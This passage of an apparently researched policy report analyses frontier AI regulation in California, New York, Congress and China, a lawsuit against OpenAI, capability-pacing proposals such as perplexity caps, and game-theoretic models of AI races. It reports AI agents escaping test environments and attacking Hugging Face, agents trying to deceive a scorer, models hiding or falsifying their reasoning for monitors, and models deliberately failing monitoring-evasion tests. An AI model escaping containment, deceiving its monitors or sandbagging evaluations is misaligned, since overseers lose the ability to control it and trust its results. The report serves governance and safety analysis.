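SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require them to let anyone check the assessment. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees get less protection, though they may be the first to notice a problem.

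Under SB 53, California can't refuse permission for a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the developers' duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such large companies, which may worry more about the publicity of a case.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, because the governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

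The future of such state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal those laws, which only Congress or the courts can set aside.

### Three bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By early December, three proposals stood out. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on how a model would come to be blocked.

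Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for releases of advanced models, so the regulator could block a release by not acting.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. A developer could release its model unless the regulator found it dangerous and intervened. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July, and the Democrat Lori Trahan cosponsored it. It combined transparency, independent audits and incident reports, and placed heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards rather than a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised it, and none of the three proposals would now override stronger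 state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could spot a dangerous model before its developer proposed to release it. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

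The choice between approval and intervention matters most when the regulator is overworked. Suppose the regulator needs 60 days to check a model that its developer wants to release in 30. A licensing law would make the public wait another month for a model that may be harmless. If the regulator has only a power to intervene, the developer can release the model half-checked, and a later order to withdraw it would achieve almost nothing if its weights are public. A legislator who expects the regulator to be short of staff therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. Approval looks like the safer default for models able to attack power grids, provided the law sets the regulator a deadline, but it would be hard to justify for most other models.

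### China: binding rules and guidance

China has no general AI statute. Its main binding rules for these models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and use lawfully sourced training data. If the service produces illegal content, the company must remove it, report it to the authorities, and retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a repeat.

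Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements work much like a licence. Under a 2024 technical document, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Nearly all of the 31 risks on the document's list concern content that is politically forbidden, discriminatory, commercially unlawful or harmful to someone's rights, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computer networks.

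China can therefore stop a chatbot before its launch. The EU lacks this power, and the United States has not written it into law. But China mostly uses the power to test for other things. The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public, so they do not cover a frontier model used only internally.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mention AI in the law for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and ethical norms, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no specific duty on developers. The amendments also raise fines, which have a more immediate effect. A network operator whose security failures have especially serious consequences, such as the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions,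 now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, with no penalty of its own for ignoring it. Chinese standards bodies published the first version in September 2024 and a second a year later. The second version covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and the spread of flaws through open-weight models. These are much the same dangers that the EU's Code addresses. The framework may shape future standards, which regulators can then apply when they review a filing. Until that happens, a Chinese developer breaks no rule by not testing for loss of control.

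### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose an unreleased frontier model escapes while its developer is testing it. It attacks a hospital's computers and shuts them down, and a patient dies. The table lists the reporting duties that would follow in each jurisdiction. Its last column covers the real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which nobody was hurt.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Did they cover the Hugging Face attack? |
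|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyberattack, 10 for a death | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Arguable, because the main model was unreleased |
| US federal | Nobody, under any AI-specific rule | None | None | No |
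| California: SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to a suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Doubtful, because nobody was hurt |
| New York: RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, because it starts in January 2027 |
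| China: Cybersecurity Law and incident-reporting rules | Provincial internet regulator. For critical infrastructure, the sector's authority and the police | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 10 million yuan | No, but a similar attack in China could count |

China has by far the shortest deadlines, but they come from general network security rules that took effect in November 2025. They apply to the operator of the affected network, which in the example is the hospital. The developer would have to report only if the incident had also seriously harmed its own network. The authorities would learn quickly that a hospital was under attack, but not necessarily that an AI model was responsible.

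The EU and the American states put the duty to report incidents on the developer, which has the logs and can explain what went wrong. Their deadlines start only when the developer knows of the incident or, in some cases, has good reason to suspect it. OpenAI has maintained that it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days later. A two-day reporting deadline would not have helped much in that case, but a duty to monitor test runs might have.

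Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents in July did try to deceive an automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies. A law meant to give early warning should probably not leave the most serious known case so open to dispute.

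Federal criminal law does not fill the gap. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main offence in such cases requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agents escaped from a test.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is the first state to ask a court to hold a developer responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

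The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after deliberately removing safeguards that it builds into its public products. It also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

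The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, both of which long predate frontier AI. It does not cite SB 53, but that law may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The older laws fit the facts better, though. A nuisance claim does not require a death or injury, and the unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public. OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. If the state can prove that this was untrue, it can use those assurances as evidence against the company. Developers might respond by promising less, which is a good reason for a statute to set the minimum content of a safety framework.

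The investigation has also shown how little the state could learn through subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says it still lacks details of all the incidents known to the company. A lawsuit gives it stronger means of obtaining documents, but the process is slow. If SB 53 had required reports of near misses, the attorney general might have had a list of the 80 incidents before suing.

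OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This reply has some support, since METR has documented incidents at all the major companies. METR has also told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But pointing to the same problem at other companies does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

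The size of any penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so counting each of the 80 incidents as one violation would cap the penalty at $200,000. Courts can instead count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million on that basis against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

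The injunction the state seeks could matter more than the money. It would order OpenAI to stop testing in ways that endanger the public. To write it, a judge would have to decide how securely a developer must isolate its agents and how closely people must watch them. No American statute yet specifies either. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers with similar test environments would have good reason to pay attention to it.

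## Should the pace or the level of AI capability be limited?

Most of the rules described so far let developers keep making more capable models, provided they check each one. Some scientists, and lately some developers, want to restrict development itself. Restrictions could limit the pace, so that capability grows more slowly, or the level, by setting a ceiling that developers may not cross until they have met certain conditions. A ceiling far above today's models would slow nobody for years, while a slower pace with no ceiling would only postpone any danger from more capable models. A government worried about both the speed of progress and the dangers of highly capable models would therefore need both kinds of limit.

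### Ways to restrict development

A pause is a fixed period during which developers do not train models more capable than the current best. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer agreed. A pause does not require anyone to determine which abilities are dangerous, but it ends on a set date even if nobody has used the time well.

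A cap on training compute forbids runs that use more than a set number of operations. A developer can tell in advance whether a run is legal, but the cap weakens as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's run, would permit a model as good as one that takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. Lawmakers could lower the cap every year, but they would have to know how fast efficiency was improving, which developers have good reason to keep secret. Another problem, raised by Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is that governments were writing laws around the scale of pre-training just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer.

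A conditional pause starts only when a test shows that a model has crossed a set threshold, such as being able to do AI research without human help. It restricts nothing before then, which makes it easier to agree to. But it depends on tests that models can increasingly recognise as tests, and the developer running them would lose money if a result triggered the pause.

Unlike a pause, which ends unless somebody renews it, a ban with conditions for lifting it continues until somebody shows that the conditions hold. Developers could also agree on steps in capability and take each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, which is roughly what OpenAI now proposes.

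### The superintelligence statement

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. The statement, reproduced in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports the project. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the usual idea of a system far beyond humans at nearly everything. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

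Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. This description understates the demand, because a drug company can meet a safety requirement with its own trials, but no single developer can produce a scientific consensus, let alone public support. The statement also doesn't specify how large a majority is needed or who would measure it. A legislature could settle both points, but it would be hard to set the required majority without giving a small group of dissenting experts a veto.

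A poll the institute published alongside the statement found that 64% of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% support the present, largely unregulated approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that conclusion, because a person can dislike the status quo without opposing a race.

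### Is capability outrunning safety?

The case for limits rests on three premises: capability is growing faster than the methods for keeping AI safe, some errors may be irreversible, and developers racing each other will not stop unless their rivals do.

There is good evidence that progress in AI capabilities has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting around April 2024. Nobody has a comparable index for safety, so the claim that safety is falling behind is based on incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in and on the judgement of people who work in the field.

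In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

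The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot establish what most employees believe. But the companies did not dispute the account in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Critics can fairly object that without a measure of safety, nobody can say how much AI development should slow down. This makes it hard to decide how strict a limit should be, but it is a weaker reason to have no limit. Another objection is that a pause would leave safety researchers with less to study, because they learn from capable models. If Mills's sources are right, developers already have models well beyond what they can control, so researchers would still have plenty to study.

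### Irreversible errors and lost benefits

In September 2026 several AI pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of potential human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Nobody has yet seen such a loss of control, even in the attack on Hugging Face, so the warning rests on a forecast. Some smaller mistakes are already irreversible, though, such as publishing the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

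Delay also causes irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants developers to slow down, because he thinks work on the risks needs time to catch up.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 15 million deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, more than 500 times as many. By this rough calculation, which counts only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. People who take Christiano's warning seriously will think a delay could easily achieve that, but those who think the danger is fanciful will disagree, and the calculation can't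 settle who is right.

The calculation also assumes that developers would use the year to reduce the risk. If they only waited while less careful rivals caught up, the delay would lead to 15 million deaths without reducing the risk.

### Will developers stop alone?

OpenAI's leaders say the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. So a developer in a race will sometimes stop unilaterally. The premise requires only the weaker claim that no developer will stop for long while its competitors carry on, and the mention of a competitive cost somewhat supports that claim.

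An agreement among developers would spread the burden of slowing down among those who join, but a rival outside it, at home or abroad, could take the lead. Amodei himself says that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. How much a slowdown would harm the United States depends on the size of its lead and on whether China would slow down too. The large American advantage in computing hardware suggests that the United States could withstand a short, moderate slowdown even if China did not join, but a long one would be much riskier.

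Limits can also concentrate power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. The risk of concentrating power depends on the form of the limit, since a ban on new training runs would preserve the lead of whoever already had the best model, whereas a ceiling on capability would let competitors catch up.

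Some people Mills quotes favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would give a few firms sole use of the strongest AI. It also does little about loss of control, since "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as Anthropic's spokesperson said.

### Why the Trump administration refuses to slow down

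President Trump's reasons overlap with the objections above. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September 2026 Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The administration also argues that the companies can govern themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" when six of them signed the White House accord that day, and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

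The last reason is the weakest. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and his essay that month had warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. The accord sets no limit on capability. The concern about American dominance is more serious, but talks with other countries could ease it. Three days after the ceremony, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down that option too. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so the administration could still change course.

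The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, so a law against superintelligence would now have to define the word especially carefully.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They present these limits as compatible with progress and still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits would rise as confidence grew in the methods for making AI safe, secure and aligned with human intentions, and as people themselves became more capable. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work.

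Altman and Brockman would keep a limit on AI even after researchers know how to make it do what people want, the point at which the usual case for slowing down no longer calls for one. Their reason is that people cannot really oversee a system if they cannot follow what it is doing. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their concern that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control". They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

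This is a remarkable position for a company whose business is building more capable AI, but it is not yet a plan. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. A limit on how far AI may exceed human capability also needs a measure that covers both, and the one OpenAI has suggested covers only AI.

### Perplexity, with an example

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity as that measure. It describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training.

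A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of these is 0.01, and its fourth root, about 0.32, is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by that figure, or about 3.2. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a perplexity of about 2.2.

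Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. A lower loss is better. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, which uses internal code kept out of training. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the models that began to solve those problems.

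Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit based on it avoids the main defect of a compute cap. It has also stayed informative, while ordinary benchmarks stopped being informative within months.

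The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach either. A committee choosing between loss limits of 0.74 and 0.70 today would be guessing which abilities each would permit.

### Kaplan's reply

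Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

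| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost identical by loss but 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. OpenAI's curve shows the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025. Loss has fallen quickly since then, so a cap would have more effect now.

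Developers can also manipulate measured perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and one token in every hundred is a symbol that programmers can do without. Training the model to give that symbol a probability of one in a million would raise its measured loss to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Competent auditors would probably catch this, but they would need access to the training data and code. Even honest developers' losses are on different scales, because each developer tests on its own code.

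Kaplan's most important objection is that a cap on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means available, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were preoccupied with how a scorer would grade them. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow capability gains and still raise the risk.

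Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last fits his main goal of preventing AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight. A combination is harder to game than a single number, but some of its parts would be less reliable. A model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitors can deliberately fail it, whereas perplexity can be measured without the finished model's cooperation.

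### How much would a perplexity cap slow progress?

The best available estimate of how much a strict cap would slow progress comes from models whose weights are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A strict cap would therefore, at most, roughly halve the rate of progress.

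Ivanov is not sure the result carries over to the leading developers' closed models. Under a cap, those developers would also put more effort into everything it did not cover, so progress might slow by less than half. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If so, the cap would not prevent the development its supporters fear most.

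Capability could also surge when the cap ends. Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year and a cap holds it still for one year, while researchers keep finding better methods that they are not allowed to use. When the cap lifts, developers could apply a year's discoveries at once, and capability might rise by 20 points in the second year. Society would have gained a year to prepare but would then face much faster change. Larsen and colleagues reply that this is worse than no cap only if the harm from the surge outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that relaxing the cap gradually would soften the surge. They would also like to limit research on better training methods, though compliance with that limit would be far harder to check.

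They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because developers could extend a working standard later. This seems right, as long as some limit on reinforcement learning comes with it or soon after. Pachocki has not said who would judge compliance. The developers could start with an outside body that runs one shared test on all their models, which would also deal with the problem of different scales.

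## Why is it hard for states to act together on AI safety?

A perplexity limit adopted by American developers would not bind their Chinese rivals, so each government must set its policy while guessing at the other's. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, helps explain when two governments will race towards a catastrophe they both fear.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose either to restrain their developers or to let them race. If both restrain, each gains 6. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 5. If one or both race, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case each state loses 40 instead of receiving any gains.

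A state whose rival restrains gets 6 if it restrains too. If it races, it can expect

10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p.

This is more than 6 when p is below 0.08, or 8%.

If the rival races, the state faces the same probability p of catastrophe whether or not it races too. Restraint is worth −40p, and racing is worth 5(1 − p) − 40p = 5 − 45p. Racing is therefore worth 5 − 5p more, so it is the better response unless catastrophe is certain.

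Below 8%, racing dominates, meaning that it gives a state a higher expected payoff whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and expect at most 5 each, although each could have had 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it.

When the risk is above 8%, a state does best by restraining if it trusts its rival to restrain, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The table shows one state's expected payoffs at two levels of risk, one below 8% and one above.

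| What the two states do | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival restrains | 7.5 | 0 |
| It restrains, its rival races | −2 | −8 |
| Both race | 2.75 | −4 |

The greater the danger, the less a state needs to trust its rival. If the risk is p and a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q, restraint is the better choice when q is above 5(1 − p)/(1 + 45p). The state has to be 82% confident in its rival's restraint when the risk is 10%, but only 40% confident when the risk is 20%.

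Nobody knows the true value of p, so each government acts on its own estimate. Suppose one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The sceptical government races whatever the other does. If the worried one realises this, it races too, because by its own estimate racing yields −4 and holding back yields −8. Convincing one government of the danger therefore achieves little unless the other is also convinced and each knows that the other is.

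*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between a race and a pause, describes a shift in the literature, with some scholars now arguing that the AI race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. They think a race makes great-power war and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. In the game above, that holds only if both governments put the risk above 8%, and even then a rational state that distrusts its rival will race.

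### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the probability of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 25% with two. If its rival races, a state then gets −4 from restraint and −6.25 from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice whether or not the rival races, and neither state needs to trust the other. This holds only if the second racer more than doubles the risk. Two independent risks of 10% combine to only 19%, so competition would also have to make both sides more careless.

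The states in the game choose once, whereas real governments choose repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. Each can hold back for now and threaten to race if the other does, which can keep both from racing even when the risk is below 8%. The threat doesn't deter a state that expects to win before its rival can respond.

Real states also aren't single decision-makers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more elaborate model of a race between two equal powers, notes that private companies and smaller states may be players too. It also assumes at first that both sides learn to make AI safe at the same rate. If one side invests more in safety, the two face different risks, and each government may convince itself that its own victory would be safer.

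### When more information raises the risk

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), long predates the current competition. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

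A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad for the team as a disaster. A high value of the parameter μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team wins with probability 1/n, and its AI is then slightly more likely to fail. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.

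Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two other cases, in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

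Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners on safety matters more than skill, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. For example, with two teams and both enmity (e) and the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (μ) set at 0.2, the risk is 89% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they know each other's too.

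In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and the political scientist Robert Trager complicated the earlier result. They found that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but harder if they discover they are close. Trager and other colleagues have also studied what happens when safety research makes precautions cheaper. Competitors may use the savings to go faster, as drivers with better brakes sometimes do, so the research may reduce the risk less than the researchers hoped.

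Secrecy can interfere with building trust, a drawback that Armstrong and colleagues mention only in a footnote. In a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Low risk sustains perpetual racing, as in the two-state game. High risk rules out perpetual racing, whereas in the two-state game high risk only makes mutual restraint possible. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

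The two results are compatible, because the teams in the 2013 model cannot make agreements. Without an agreement, rivals may race harder once they know how close they are, but once they have one, each needs to know whether the other is keeping it. The most useful arrangement would therefore reveal whether a state is respecting a limit and little else about its progress.

### Safety as a global public good

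Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits this definition, so states have a reason to let others pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs one state $3 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over ten states, including the one that pays. The world gains $7 billion, but the state that pays avoids only $1 billion of damage and loses $2 billion overall. If each of the ten states paid for one such measure, each would gain $7 billion.

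Some kinds of safety are easier to supply than others. A method for controlling AI systems has to be discovered only once, so a rich state may find it worth funding alone. Preventing a loss of control depends on the least careful developer, so one state's precautions may be wasted if another takes none.

Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experiments modelled on climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid a collective catastrophe. When players do not know how much money is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. These experiments are weak evidence about governments, but governments face the same uncertainty because nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable.

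### A secret shared with one government

The discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026 illustrates how secrecy obstructs cooperation. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. The company and its rivals disclosed far less about what they found next.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether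 all of them did.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing week in which the public learned of a threat to encryption. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later the NSA cited different, private disclosures from AI companies and called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day it joined two other US bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

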